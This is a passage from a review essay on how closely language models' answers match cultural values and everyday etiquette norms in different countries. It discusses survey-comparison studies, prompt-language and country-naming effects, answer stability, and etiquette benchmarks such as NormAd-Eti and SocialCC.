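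The comparison with models is also limited because it left out Nigeria, Cameroon and the United Arab Emirates, which the original survey covered. It therefore includes no country from Africa or the Middle East, where Tao and colleagues found the largest mismatches.

The match between people's profiles and the models' also depends heavily on how often a model mentions buildings, because on average 45% of the categories in people's answers were architecture and physical spaces. This may be because the question mentioned artefacts and many people named a temple or a monument. The models wrote long descriptions that touched on nearly everything, so their profiles were much flatter.

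The flat profiles also help explain why the three models' errors had correlations of about 0.97 with one another. Each error is the model's share minus the human share, and the human share is the same for all three models, so models with nearly flat profiles will have almost identical errors even if they have little else in common. Van Liemt and colleagues take the correlations as evidence of a shared bias from training. Even a model that mentions customs as often as Indonesians do may describe them wrongly.

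### Naming a country in the prompt

Tao and colleagues also told the models to answer as an average human being born and living in each of 107 countries and territories, using ten wordings of the prompt for most of the models. Naming the country reduced the average distance between GPT-4o's answers and the local population's from 2.42 to 1.57 units. Recent models moved closer to the local population in 71% to 81% of countries.

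| GPT-4o's distance from survey answers in | No country named | Country named |
|---|---|---|
| Jordan | 4.10 | 0.36 |
| Taiwan | 2.40 | 3.94 |
| Switzerland | 0.45 | 2.48 |
| Finland | 0.20 | 2.43 |

GPT-4o resembled Jordan least but could estimate its answers well when asked to. It resembled Finland most, yet naming Finland made the model's answers much worse. Although these are extreme cases, they show that ranking countries by how closely the model resembles them can't substitute for ranking them by how well it knows them.

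Luther and Brown (2025), in *The American Ghost in the Machine*, ran a similar test on newer models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek V3.1. They used Hofstede's survey, whose 24 questions, many about work, yield scores on six dimensions. When the prompt named no country, five of the eight models were closest to the United States of the six countries tested. Naming a country reduced the total distance for seven of the eight models. Across all models, the distance fell by 22% for India, 19% for Japan and 17% for China, but rose by 4% for Iran and 14% for France. When the prompt named France, all eight models were closer to the United States than to France.

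If the French result is right, models do not always portray Western countries well. But the measurements are uncertain because, as Bulté and Rigouts Terryn (2025) point out in *LLMs and Cultural Values*, each of Hofstede's dimensions includes a constant that is not published with the country scores. Without it, researchers can compare differences between populations but not a model's absolute score with a country's. Luther and Brown chose constants that put the midpoint of each dimension at 50 and then compared absolute scores. Other constants could have made a different country the nearest. This uncertainty also affects their finding that the two DeepSeek models, although Chinese, differed from China's scores by an average of more than 40 points per dimension.

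Research on moral concerns gives evidence that distance still matters when models are told which country to consider. In *Do AI Systems Accurately Estimate Moral Diversity Around the Globe?*, Zewail, Figueroa and colleagues (2026) compared models' estimates of moral norms in 48 nations with survey answers from 90,802 people. They published the full study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* as *Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models*. The researchers asked models from OpenAI, Meta and Google how the average person in each country would rate statements about six concerns, such as care, loyalty and purity, on a scale from one to five (Dolan, 2026, *Scientists tested AI's moral compass*).

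The models overestimated moral concern in Western countries such as Canada and Australia and underestimated it in countries such as Nigeria, Morocco and Indonesia. Their errors were largest for the Middle East and Sub-Saharan Africa. The same general pattern appeared with a second theory of morality and data from 63 countries.

This seems to conflict with GPT-4o's accurate answers for Jordan, since both studies tested GPT-4o. The questions may explain the difference. A model can do well on Tao and colleagues' ten questions by knowing that Jordan is religious and traditional, but estimating how strongly Jordanians feel about equality or fair rewards takes more detailed knowledge. Some of the apparent underestimation could also come from how people use rating scales. If people in some countries choose high ratings more readily, a model that doesn't account for this will seem to underrate their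 moral concern. That would still be an error in predicting survey answers, but it would be weaker evidence that the model lacks knowledge of their morality.

The moral study's results may also have an explanation other than distance from the United States. Atari, who also co-wrote that study, told Dolan that AI may estimate values more accurately for countries with greater press freedom, such as the Netherlands and Sweden. A free press may mean more public writing about what people in a country think, which would help a model whether or not the country resembles the United States.

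### The language of the prompt

How closely a model's answers match a society's may also depend on the language of the prompt. A model might answer more like Iranians in Persian than in English, because most of the Persian text it learned from was written by Iranians. Bulté and Rigouts Terryn separated the effect of language from that of naming a culture. They asked ten models 63 questions from Hofstede's survey and the World Values Survey in eleven languages, each paired with a different country. One version of the prompt was in the local language and asked for a human perspective. A second, also in the local language, named the nationality, and a third named the nationality but was in English.

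They then correlated the models' answers with those of the local population across 23 of the World Values Survey questions. This table gives the averages for the ten models, with CFst from the United States added:

| Country | CFst | Local language only | Local language, nationality named | English, nationality named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0 | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| India | 0.093 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.20 |
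| Japan | 0.115 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| Iran | 0.150 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| Egypt | 0.234 | 0.26 | 0.41 | 0.48 |
| Average of all 11 countries | | 0.47 | 0.57 | 0.55 |

Naming the nationality helped more than using the local language. A prompt in the local language alone raised the match by an average of 0.08 compared with prompts aimed at other countries, while both kinds of prompt that named the nationality raised it by 0.16. Prompts in Russian that didn't name a nationality made the answers less like those of Russians.

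Bulté and Rigouts Terryn showed the difference between language and nationality more clearly by comparing, question by question, how the models' answers and people's answers varied between countries. On the World Values Survey questions, the average correlation was 0.23 with the local language alone, 0.38 with the local language and a named nationality, and 0.44 with English and a named nationality. Changing the language changed the answers about as much as naming a nationality did, but the changes matched real differences between countries less closely. For example, people's answers on whether homosexuality is justifiable differ enormously between countries, but the models rated it highly justifiable in most settings.

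In the table, the models matched Japan far better than India, even though CFst places India slightly closer to the United States than it places Japan. This is what one would expect if development affected resemblance more than distance did, but it is only one pair of countries. Japanese respondents also answered this study's questions much like Americans, Germans and the Dutch, so Japan may be closer to the United States on these subjects than it is overall.

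When the English prompt named the nationality, the order among India, Iran and Egypt was the opposite of what distance predicts, and Egypt had the best match. The Egyptian figures are not fully comparable, because the survey in Egypt left out four of the 23 questions, on homosexuality, prostitution, casual sex and sex before marriage. The survey in Iran also left out two of these.

Official support for a language doesn't seem to determine how well a model's answers match those of people in a country where it is spoken, either. Meta tuned Llama 3.1 for Hindi and Portuguese but not for Dutch or Japanese, yet its answers matched those from the Netherlands and Japan much better than those from India and Brazil.

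Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025), in *Multilingual != Multicultural*, tested whether models' answers were closer to local or American values. Without naming a country, they asked six models in Danish, Dutch, English and Portuguese to imagine surveying ten random people on a topic, then compared the share in favour with real survey results. Five of the six models were closer to American than to Dutch values when answering in Dutch, and three were closer to American than to Danish values in Danish. None were closer to American than to local values in Portuguese, the only non-English language in the study that belongs to a large country outside Europe (Brazil) as well as a small European one (Portugal).

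Models that were better at a language did not always match its speakers better. In Google's Gemma family, the more skilled models matched speakers more closely in all four languages. Among OpenAI's models, this was true only in English, and in Dutch the more skilled models matched speakers less closely.

The Dutch results look inconsistent with those of Bulté and Rigouts Terryn, who found that answers to Dutch prompts correlated slightly more with those of people in the Netherlands (0.84) than with those of Americans (0.81). When two populations give such similar answers, small differences in method can decide which one a model seems to match better. Studies of language effects are more informative when the local population differs a good deal from Americans.

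Other studies find that language changes a model's answers without reliably making them more local. Zhong, Yun and Sun (2024), in *Cultural Value Differences of LLMs*, found that models expressed fairly consistent values within one language but could answer the same question differently in another. Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026) compared one multilingual model's moral judgments in several languages with survey data. The judgments varied by language but still matched Western, rich and democratic countries best. The moral study that Dolan describes included a further test with 4,666 people in nine non-English-speaking countries. Even when prompted in local languages such as Arabic and Urdu, the models underestimated moral concern in non-Western populations.

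### Whether the answers are stable enough to compare

All these comparisons assume that a model's answers are stable enough to compare. *Randomness, Not Representation*, a 2025 paper by Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, disputes this. A model may change its answer because the options are in a different order, whereas a person who strongly opposes divorce will probably still oppose it if an interviewer rephrases the question. If a model's answers change this way, its position on a map of world values means little.

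Rystrøm and colleagues asked models about the same topics in different wordings and correlated the results. Models scored lower on this measure of consistency than repeated samples of human survey answers, which scored between 0.66 and 0.84. They were especially inconsistent in languages other than English. A model's consistency was also a better predictor of how well it matched a population than its skill in the language was.

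Bulté and Rigouts Terryn found a different kind of instability when they asked questions without requesting a human perspective. Asked how important leisure was in its life, GPT-4 sometimes said very important and sometimes said not at all important, explaining that an AI does not need leisure. The researchers excluded all such answers from their comparisons. Models were quite consistent when the wording stayed the same, with on average 87% of a model's repeated answers to a question matching its most common answer. Asking a question many times can therefore give a precise result that would not hold under another wording.

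Random instability would not by itself produce a decline with distance. If a model's answers contain random error, its correlation with every country shrinks by the same factor:

observed correlation = true correlation × √R

Here R is the reliability of the model's answers, from 0 for pure noise to 1 for no noise. If R is 0.5, true correlations of 0.8 with one country and 0.4 with another fall to 0.57 and 0.28, but their order stays the same. Noise in GPT's answers would therefore have made the pattern in *Which Humans?* harder to see.

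A systematic habit is a more serious problem because asking the question 1,000 times will not remove it. If a model tends to choose the first option, it will seem to resemble countries where people happen to choose that option often. The best check is to look for the same pattern with different questions and formats. The broad contrast between Western and non-Western countries passes this test reasonably well. It appears in the 262 variables of *Which Humans?*, in Tao and colleagues' ten questions with varied wordings, and in Bulté and Rigouts Terryn's results for ten models.

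Atari and colleagues also found that GPT answered most like people in Western countries on a task with no rating scale. They gave GPT sets of three words, such as "shampoo", "hair" and "beard", and asked which two were most closely related. People in Western countries more often pair things of the same kind, here hair and beard, while people elsewhere more often pair things used together, here hair and shampoo. GPT's choices were closest to those of people in the Netherlands, Finland, Sweden and Ireland.

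Findings about which country a model is closest to are less consistent. GPT-4 was closest to Australia in Tao and colleagues' study. In Luther and Brown's, it was closest to Iran and at least moderately similar to all six countries except the United States. The contradiction may come partly from the constants in Hofstede's formulas and partly from the studies' different questions, but it leaves little reason to trust a claim that a model "is" American or Finnish.

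The average benefit of naming a country is better supported than the results for particular countries, since it appears in three studies with different questions and models. Tao and colleagues' finding that GPT-4o got worse when they named Finland is more convincing than Luther and Brown's result for France because it is based on ten wordings. The trends across nine countries are too uncertain to add much.

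Instability matters most in studies that test each country in its own language. If a model's answers are noisier in languages with less training text, they will be a worse match for the answers of people who speak those languages, even if the model has no bias toward foreign values. If those people's countries are also culturally far from the United States, the extra noise would look like an effect of cultural distance. Tao and colleagues avoided this problem by asking all their questions in English, but their results therefore don't show how the models would answer people in most of the countries studied when those people use their own language.

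### From values to manners

Even if models' answers about values most resemble those of Western populations, the models might still know a great deal about etiquette elsewhere. A person's views on abortion or trust in parliament don't show whether they know when to refuse a cup of coffee in Tehran. Training could link the two, because a society that writes little of the training text has less influence on a model's opinions and also provides fewer descriptions of its manners. But outsiders also write about manners, in travel guides and advice for business visitors, and a model can learn a rule from them without adopting anyone's values.

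The two kinds of test can also give different results for the effect of prompt language in the same country. On the value questions, when the prompt named Iranians, writing it in Persian instead of English made no real difference, with an average match of 0.40 in Persian and 0.42 in English. But Persian prompts had greatly improved how well GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek V3 handled taarof, and all three were among the ten models that Bulté and Rigouts Terryn tested on the value questions.

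## Everyday norms in 90 societies

To test models on manners instead of values, researchers need people in many societies to judge the same everyday acts. The Global Study of Everyday Norms collected such judgments in 90 societies, and some of its organisers later compared these judgments with estimates from four language models. The models were good at estimating which acts are more accepted within a society, but poor at estimating how societies differ.

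### The survey

Eriksson and colleagues surveyed 25,422 people between July 2023 and May 2024. They combined 15 behaviours with 10 situations to make 150 scenarios. The behaviours were arguing, bargaining, crying, cursing, eating, flirting, kissing, laughing, listening to music on headphones, reading a newspaper, resting, shouting in anger, singing, talking and using a mobile phone. The situations included a funeral, a job interview, a library, a bus and a party. Participants rated how appropriate each act was on a six-point scale, which the researchers coded from −2.5 (extremely inappropriate) to +2.5 (extremely appropriate). Each person rated only some of the scenarios, so a society's average for one scenario typically comes from about 54 ratings.

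The researchers asked collaborators in each society to identify any behaviour or situation that was not relevant there. The survey therefore covers acts that people do almost everywhere, which makes the ratings comparable but leaves out customs peculiar to one society. It can show how acceptable Iranians find eating on a bus, but not whether a passenger should protest when a taxi driver refuses payment. A model could predict these ratings well and still be unable to answer questions about taarof, the Iranian etiquette behind such refusals.

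The samples did not represent whole populations. Researchers recruited people by email, on social media and through survey companies, and the average participant was 27. About 70% of those with a recorded status were students. In the 54 societies with enough students to check, the students' averages correlated at 0.98 with those of the full sample, partly because students made up most of it. The participants' answers to questions about values give a better reason to trust the data. Their societies' averages on belief in God, gender equality and freedom of choice correlated at 0.73 to 0.85 with those from nationally representative surveys.

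People in different societies largely agreed. Norms varied far more between situations than between societies. The researchers concluded that someone who moves abroad will usually find mundane acts about as acceptable as they were at home.

### The models' task

Eriksson and colleagues tested GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro with English prompts that named a society and a scenario, such as arguing at a party. Each prompt asked the model to estimate the average rating that people from that society would give, using the survey's scale and up to two decimals. The researchers asked for each estimate five times and averaged the answers, which took about 67,000 requests per model.

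The researchers first tested GPT-5 and noticed that it made societies look too similar and that it distinguished them better on behaviours that people consider vulgar. Before testing the other three models, they publicly registered the prediction that both patterns would appear again, and both did in all three. The researchers used newer models, including GPT-6 and Claude Fable 5.1, to check their manuscript but did not test them on the task.

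A model can misjudge differences between societies in two ways. Suppose three societies rate an act at −1, 0 and +1. A model that estimates −0.4, 0 and +0.4 puts the societies in the right order but too close together. A model that estimates +1, 0 and −1 has the right spread but the wrong order. Compression measures the spread:

compression = SD of the model's estimates across societies ÷ SD of the survey averages across societies

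SD, the standard deviation, measures how widely numbers spread around their average. Compression is 0.4 for the first model and 1 for the second. Cross-cultural accuracy is the correlation between the estimates and the survey averages across societies. It is +1 for the first model and −1 for the second. Eriksson and colleagues calculated both measures for each scenario and averaged them over the 150 scenarios. For within-society accuracy, they correlated the estimates with the survey averages across the scenarios within each society, then averaged the correlations over societies.

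| Model | Compression | Cross-cultural accuracy | Within-society accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.27 | 0.86 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.43 | 0.24 | 0.83 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.83 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.87 |

All four models estimated the differences between societies at less than half their measured size. They were also poor at identifying which societies were stricter. A correlation of 0.23 to 0.33 means that, in a typical scenario, the estimates account for only about 5% to 11% of the variation between societies. The table does not rank the models fairly, because GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro reasoned before answering and GPT-5.4 did not.

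Errors in the survey explain little of this. Each society's average comes from a limited number of people, so even perfect knowledge of the true averages would give a cross-cultural accuracy of about 0.90 instead of 1. After the researchers corrected for chance errors in both the survey and the models' answers, cross-cultural accuracy was still only 0.26 to 0.40. Correcting the survey's spread for chance error raised compression to between 0.47 and 0.54.

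The wording of the task made little difference either. Compression stayed between 0.41 and 0.55 both when the researchers asked directly how appropriate an act was in the named society and when they used a scale from 0 to 100. Telling GPT-5 that the respondents were university students changed its estimates but raised cross-cultural accuracy only from 0.28 to 0.30.

Models show a similar shortfall on value surveys. According to *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026), models that answer as a person from a given country move only part of the way towards that country's real position. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) reports that country explained more of the variation among simulated respondents than among real people. Despite the apparent conflict, both findings can be true if simulated people from the same country answer too much alike. Suppose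 the real variance is 1 between countries and 9 within them, so that country explains 10% of the total. Halving the differences between countries cuts the variance between them to 0.25. If the variance within countries falls to 0.5, country then explains 0.25 ÷ 0.75, or 33%.

### Right within societies, wrong between them

Within-society accuracy of 0.86 and cross-cultural accuracy of 0.27 may seem hard to reconcile, but someone who knew nothing about individual societies could get a similar result. Imagine a person who knows only the worldwide average rating of each scenario and gives that number for every society. Suppose that the worldwide averages have a standard deviation of 1 point across scenarios, and that each society departs from them by amounts with a standard deviation of 0.6 points, unrelated to the averages themselves. The correlation within a society would then be:

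1 ÷ √(1² + 0.6²) = 0.86

This person would match GPT-5's within-society accuracy without being able to name any difference between Greece and Japan. The standard deviations are illustrative, but they show why a high within-society correlation is weak evidence of local knowledge.

The models' cross-cultural accuracy was above zero, so their answers reflected some information about individual societies. But a traveller could not rely on them to find out whether people mind phone calls on a bus more in one country than in another.

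Across the scenarios within a society, the models' estimates were spread 1.33 to 1.58 times as widely as the survey averages, so the low compression figures do not come from a general preference for moderate numbers. The models exaggerated the differences between acts but understated the differences between societies. Eriksson and colleagues can't say whether the models lack knowledge about particular societies, have it but don't use it in this task, or have trouble turning it into numbers.

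### Kissing, flirting and talking

Models distinguished societies much better on some behaviours than on others. These are GPT-5's results, with each figure averaged over the ten situations:

| Behaviour | Cross-cultural accuracy |
|---|---|
| Kissing | 0.62 |
| Flirting | 0.58 |
| Cursing | 0.42 |
| Laughing out loud | 0.28 |
| Arguing | 0.16 |
| Using a mobile phone | 0.12 |
| Reading a newspaper | 0.11 |
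| Talking | 0.07 |

The other models ranked the behaviours in nearly the same way. To find out what the well-estimated behaviours had in common, the researchers used another survey question, which asked whether someone who disapproves of an act would mainly consider it vulgar, inconsiderate or lacking in sense. The models distinguished societies better on behaviours for which a larger share of participants chose "vulgar". The correlation was between 0.48 and 0.54, depending on the model, after allowing for how much societies differed on each scenario. Concerns about inconsiderateness were almost unrelated to accuracy, and concerns about lack of sense had a weak negative correlation with it.

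Although there were 150 scenarios, this finding depends mostly on a comparison between 15 behaviours, because people's views on whether a behaviour such as kissing is vulgar vary little with where it happens. Only kissing, flirting and cursing score high on vulgarity. The pattern held when the researchers removed any one behaviour from GPT-5's results. But when they allowed for the small number of behaviours, the 95% interval for GPT-5.4 ran from 0.08 to 0.65.

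Eriksson and colleagues suggest that people write more about cultural differences in vulgarity, so models learn more about them. Models may also infer how permissive a society is about vulgar behaviour from its values. In the survey, societies that put individual freedom and care above loyalty, authority and purity were more permissive. They were also much less religious and more accepting of divorce, abortion and homosexuality. A country's religiosity can therefore help a model make a reasonable guess about whether kissing in a park is acceptable there, but it is little help in judging reading a newspaper in a restaurant.

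The survey also found that societies emphasising individual freedom and care are more permissive overall but relatively strict about inconsiderate behaviour. This pattern should have helped the models with inconsiderate acts, but they did not do noticeably better on them, which fits the suggestion that they learned mainly the differences people write about most.

### Does error grow with distance?

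Eriksson and colleagues compared the models' errors with the United Nations' Human Development Index, which was available for 85 of the societies. They did not test whether models do worse as cultural distance from the United States increases, using CFst or any other measure. Development is an imperfect substitute for closeness to the United States, since Japan is more developed than India but further away by CFst.

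For each society, they took the average size of the gap between a model's estimate and the survey average over the 150 scenarios. They first removed any overall offset, so a model that rated every act in a society 0.3 points too low would have no error on this measure. The errors were clearly smaller in more developed societies. But two other features of a society's ratings also predicted the errors: how atypical its norms were compared with the average of the other societies, and how widely its average ratings were spread across the scenarios. When the researchers took these into account, most of the association with development disappeared:

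| Model | Association between error and development | After adjusting for atypicality and spread |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | −0.75 | −0.14 |
| GPT-5.4 | −0.52 | +0.15 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −0.66 | −0.05 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −0.77 | −0.17 |

The first column of figures gives correlations, and the second gives regression coefficients on the same standardised scale. The adjusted figures for GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 could easily be due to chance.

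A model's error can depend on how widely a society's ratings are spread. Suppose a model estimates +2 for one behaviour and −2 for another in every society. Its error is 0.2 in a society where people's average ratings are +1.8 and −1.8, and 1.0 in a society where they are +1 and −1. The model ranks the two behaviours correctly in both societies and shows no more knowledge of the first society than of the second. Its error is five times as large in the second only because people there gave milder ratings. Removing the overall offset does not help, because the model is too high on one behaviour and too low on the other.

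All four models exaggerated the differences between acts, so they were bound to make larger errors in societies where ratings were closer together. Ratings were more spread out in more developed societies, and the correlation between spread and development (0.71) is too strong for the regression to separate their effects cleanly.

How reassuring the adjustment is depends on why ratings were milder in less developed societies. People there may distinguish less sharply between situations. The survey gives this explanation some support, because concerns that depend on the situation, such as whether laughing would disturb others, influenced ratings more in societies with a more individualistic morality. If so, the models misjudged how strong norms really are in less developed societies.

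Careless answers could also make ratings milder. If 30% of participants tick boxes at random, their answers average 0, and a true average of 1.8 shrinks to 1.26. The error of a model that estimates 2 would then rise from 0.2 to 0.74, although neither the norm nor the model's knowledge of it had changed. Carelessness is a concern because only 15,599 of the 25,422 participants passed the survey's attention check, and the pass rate varied widely between societies. The survey's main findings held when the researchers excluded people who failed the check. The model test included everyone, and its additional analyses dropped small samples but not people who failed it. But those people didn't necessarily answer at random, and the published figures don't show whether failures were more common in less developed societies.

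A model that gives nearly the same answers for every society will make larger errors for societies with unusual norms, whether or not it knows less about them. This is a kind of distance effect, but the distance is from the average society, not from the United States. The average also leans towards the West, because 38 of the 90 societies belong to the region that the researchers call the West, which includes all of Europe.

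Spread is only part of the explanation, because the models also ranked acts more accurately in some regions than in others. Correlations within societies, which are unaffected when people give milder ratings throughout, averaged 0.86 to 0.91 in the West and in Latin America, 0.81 to 0.86 in Asia, and 0.76 to 0.79 in Africa. The models were therefore somewhat worse at ranking acts in African societies, though they still knew a good deal about the norms there. Weaker knowledge, more unusual norms or noisier survey averages could produce this difference.

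To test knowledge of particular societies more directly, the researchers measured how far each society's ratings differed from the worldwide average on each scenario, and how much of that difference the models reproduced, expressed as a slope. A slope of 0.25 means that when a society rates an act 1 point more acceptable than average, the model's estimate tends to be 0.25 points above its own average for that act. A slope of 1 would mean that the model reproduced the differences in full.

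| Model | West | Latin America | Asia | Africa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.25 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.27 | 0.18 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.44 | 0.33 |

These slopes are higher in Asia than in the West for all four models, and about as high or higher in Africa. They should be highest in the West if models knew less about what makes a society distinctive the further it was from the West. Asia's higher slopes may be partly due to the type of difference involved, because large departures influence a slope most and the models were more accurate on scenarios where societies differed more. Still, there is no sign that the models knew the West's distinctive norms in more detail than Asia's.

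Another result relates more closely to distance in values. The researchers scored each society's individualism by how strongly its people put concerns such as care and liberty above loyalty, authority and purity. Sweden had one of the highest scores and Ethiopia one of the lowest. These scores did not predict how much of a society's departures the models reproduced, with slopes between −0.014 and +0.011. The scale does not measure distance from the United States, but the result does not support the idea that models reproduce the distinctive manners of less individualistic societies less well.

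The models also often misjudged how norms had changed over time within a society. For 26 societies, the researchers compared the new survey with one from 2000 to 2003 and asked the models to estimate the earlier ratings. GPT-5, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 got the direction of change right for 46% to 52% of scenarios, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so for 65%. Always answering that norms had become more permissive would have been right for 56%. The real changes were small, but these errors suggest that models have trouble with fine differences in norms even when cultural distance is not a factor.

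### Leaving out the country and changing the language

When the prompt named no society, the models seemed to use their own picture of the United States, which only partly matched what Americans reported. Their estimates for Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom were also among the closest to these default answers, and for Claude Opus 4.6 Australia's were the closest. When the researchers ranked the models' estimates for the 90 societies from most to least typical, the United States came between 40th and 81st, so its estimates were not close to the default answers simply because they were typical.

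These distances are small, however. When no society was specified, GPT-5's answers differed by an average of 0.11 points from its estimates for the United States and by 0.19 from its average across all 90 societies. Its typical error in estimating a society's actual ratings was 0.87 points.

Prompts in local languages helped only a little. The researchers repeated the task for 16 societies and 30 scenarios in languages the survey had used there, including Persian for Iran and Kinyarwanda for Rwanda. Cross-cultural accuracy rose by 0.04 to 0.12, and the average error fell by 0.02 to 0.11 points. The spread between societies grew much more in some models. For example, Claude Opus 4.6's compression went from 0.41 to 0.82, while its cross-cultural accuracy rose only from 0.24 to 0.29.

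A further experiment suggests that the extra spread came from using a different language for each country. The researchers asked about Brazil, China, Germany and Turkey in each of the four countries' languages. When GPT-5.4 answered about all four countries in the same language, the spread between them was on average no larger than in English. When it answered about each country in that country's own language, the spread roughly doubled. If a model gives higher numbers in Turkish than in German, whichever country the question concerns, then asking about Turkey in Turkish and Germany in German creates a difference unrelated to either country's manners.

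Persian prompts helped the larger models far more with taarof. The tasks may explain the difference, because a model can use set phrases to continue a Persian conversation, but the language helps much less when the model has to estimate a number.

Participants in Algeria and Saudi Arabia answered the same Arabic questionnaire, so differences in translation could not have affected the comparison between them. None of the models reproduced the differences between the two countries. On the measure where 1 means full reproduction, they scored between −0.02 and 0.10 in English and between −0.19 and 0.06 in Arabic. The models may be treating the two as interchangeable Arab societies. However, the Saudi survey left out kissing, the behaviour on which models distinguish societies best. The comparison also uses at most 30 scenarios, so chance errors in the survey could hide a modest ability to tell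 the countries apart.

### Models against individual natives

Models do much better when compared with individual people. In *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) used 555 Americans' ratings of 555 scenarios on a scale from 0 to 9. They asked models to estimate the average rating and measured how far each model and each participant was from it. GPT-4.5 was closer to the average than every participant. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were closer than at least 96% of them.

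The models still made some mistakes. GPT-4.5 estimated that Americans would rate reading in church at 2.73, but their average rating was 6.43. The researchers think participants had hymns and scripture in mind, while the model treated reading as a distraction from the service.

The comparison favours the models because they predicted the average, while participants gave their own opinions. An American who knows that most people accept cursing in a bar, but personally dislikes it, would seem wrong about American norms. In a 2026 paper, *Large language models outperform humans at estimating society's everyday norms*, the same research group gave people and models the same task by asking 320 people to estimate American norms. Six models clearly outperformed the average person. People often chose extreme answers even when asked for a population average.

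A group of people did much better than its individual members, because they made different mistakes that largely cancelled out. Averaging several models helped little, since their mistakes were similar. If the errors of k estimators are equally large and have a correlation of ρ with one another, the error of their average, relative to a single estimator's, is:

√[ρ + (1 − ρ)/k]

In the earlier American study, the correlations between different models' errors ranged from 0.29 to 0.60. With a correlation of 0.5, averaging four models would reduce the error to 79% of a single model's, and adding more models could never reduce it below 71%. If people's errors had a correlation of only 0.05, averaging 100 people would reduce the error to 24% of one person's. Combining people's estimates with the models' gave the best results.

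For the 90 societies, the supplement to the model test compares each model with the native participants in each society. It gives the share of participants whose own ratings were further from their society's average than the model's estimates were:

| Model | Lowest society | Average over 90 societies | Highest society |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 5% | 55% | 94% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2% | 46% | 92% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 17% | 82% | 99% |
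| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4% | 58% | 99% |

GPT-5 was closer to the average than at least 97.8% of participants in the American study, but in a typical society here it was closer than only 55%. Better knowledge of American norms can't explain the whole gap. Even in its best society of the 90, GPT-5 was ahead of only 94% of participants, so its result for the United States must also be lower here than in the American study. Some of the gap therefore comes from differences between the studies, such as their scenarios, scales and samples. The supplement does not name the lowest and highest societies, so it can't show whether the models lost their advantage in those furthest from the United States.

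Native participants again gave their own opinions, and they had only six options. If a society's average was +1, a model could answer exactly +1, but the closest a participant could get was +0.5 or +1.5, half a point off. Across many scenarios, even a native who always chose the option nearest the average would be off by about a quarter of a point.

Claude Opus 4.6 did best in the comparison with natives, although it had the lowest cross-cultural accuracy of the four models. It did better because its estimates were less exaggerated, with a typical error of 0.68 points compared with 0.85 to 0.93 for the others. A model's estimates can be closer to a society's average than most natives are, even if they capture little of what makes that society different from others.

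## Etiquette benchmarks that compare countries

The survey of everyday norms left out customs peculiar to one society, such as leaving a little food on the plate in Egypt, but etiquette benchmarks cover many of them. Researchers turn written descriptions of a country's manners into stories or questions with a fixed correct answer, then compare a model's scores between countries or regions. Scores have differed by region on several benchmarks, but features of the tests could produce such differences even if models knew every society's manners equally well.

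### From a written norm to a fixed answer

*NormAd* (Rao, Yerukola and colleagues, 2025) introduced NormAd-Eti, a benchmark of about 2,600 short stories covering 75 countries. The norms come from the etiquette pages of the Cultural Atlas, the Australian website also used as a source for the taarof answer key. GPT-4 turned the norms into stories about eating, visiting, gifts and basic etiquette. Each story is followed by a question about whether a character's action was acceptable, and the answer is yes, no or neither. In one story based on Egyptian etiquette, Michael finishes everything on his plate at a friend's dinner party to show how much he enjoyed the meal. The answer is no, because the Cultural Atlas recommends leaving a small amount.

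The stories never mention a country. The model gets that information separately, at one of three levels of detail. It may see only the name "Egypt", the name with an abstract value such as appreciation for the host's effort, or the explicit rule about leaving food. A model that sees only the name has to know the custom, while a model given the rule only has to compare the story with a sentence in the prompt.

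*EtiCor++* (Dwivedi, Singh and Modi, 2025) uses a simpler format on a larger scale. It has 47,720 statements, up from about 35,000 in the original EtiCor (2023), drawn from travel sites, government pages and cultural guides, including the Cultural Atlas. Each statement belongs to one of five world regions and has a label for whether the behaviour is acceptable there. One statement for the Middle East and Africa is that a small burp shows satisfaction.

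*SocialCC* (Wu, Lian et al., 2025) tests models in conversation instead. Its 3,060 scenarios cover 60 countries and draw on the Cultural Atlas for customs and the World Values Survey for opinions. The tested model plays a character with a practical goal, such as choosing where to celebrate. A second model plays a character who proposes something offensive, such as a barbecue pork buffet when one friend in the group is from Saudi Arabia. The tested model scores a point for awareness if it notices the problem unprompted. If it doesn't, the other character hints that something may be wrong, and the model can still score a point for knowledge by naming the custom.

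### Scores with and without the rule

In the published NormAd-Eti results, the best models scored below 82% when given the explicit rule, while people scored above 95%. When given the country and an abstract value instead, the best models scored below 60% and people scored above 90%. The 82% figure apparently excludes GPT-4, which scored 87.6% but had written the stories.

Only two Indian graduate students judged the 480 stories from around the world with the rule in front of them, and their answers matched the key 95.6% of the time. They didn't need to know anything about the countries, so this score mainly reflects careful reading. Rao and colleagues also recruited three graduate students each from China, India and South Korea. Each group judged 12 stories from its own country, given the country and value, and the majority answer matched the key in 91.6% of cases (33 of 36 stories, with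 a 95% confidence interval of about 78% to 97%). Nobody judged stories with only the country's name, and the study has no comparable score for people from Africa or the Middle East.

The model scores are now mainly of historical interest. Singh, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *When "Neutral" Means Irrelevant*, ran a corrected version of the benchmark on seven models, including two strong ones from 2026:

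| | Explicit rule | Country and value | Country only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 92.8% | 71.5% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 89.5% | 62.6% | 55.9% |

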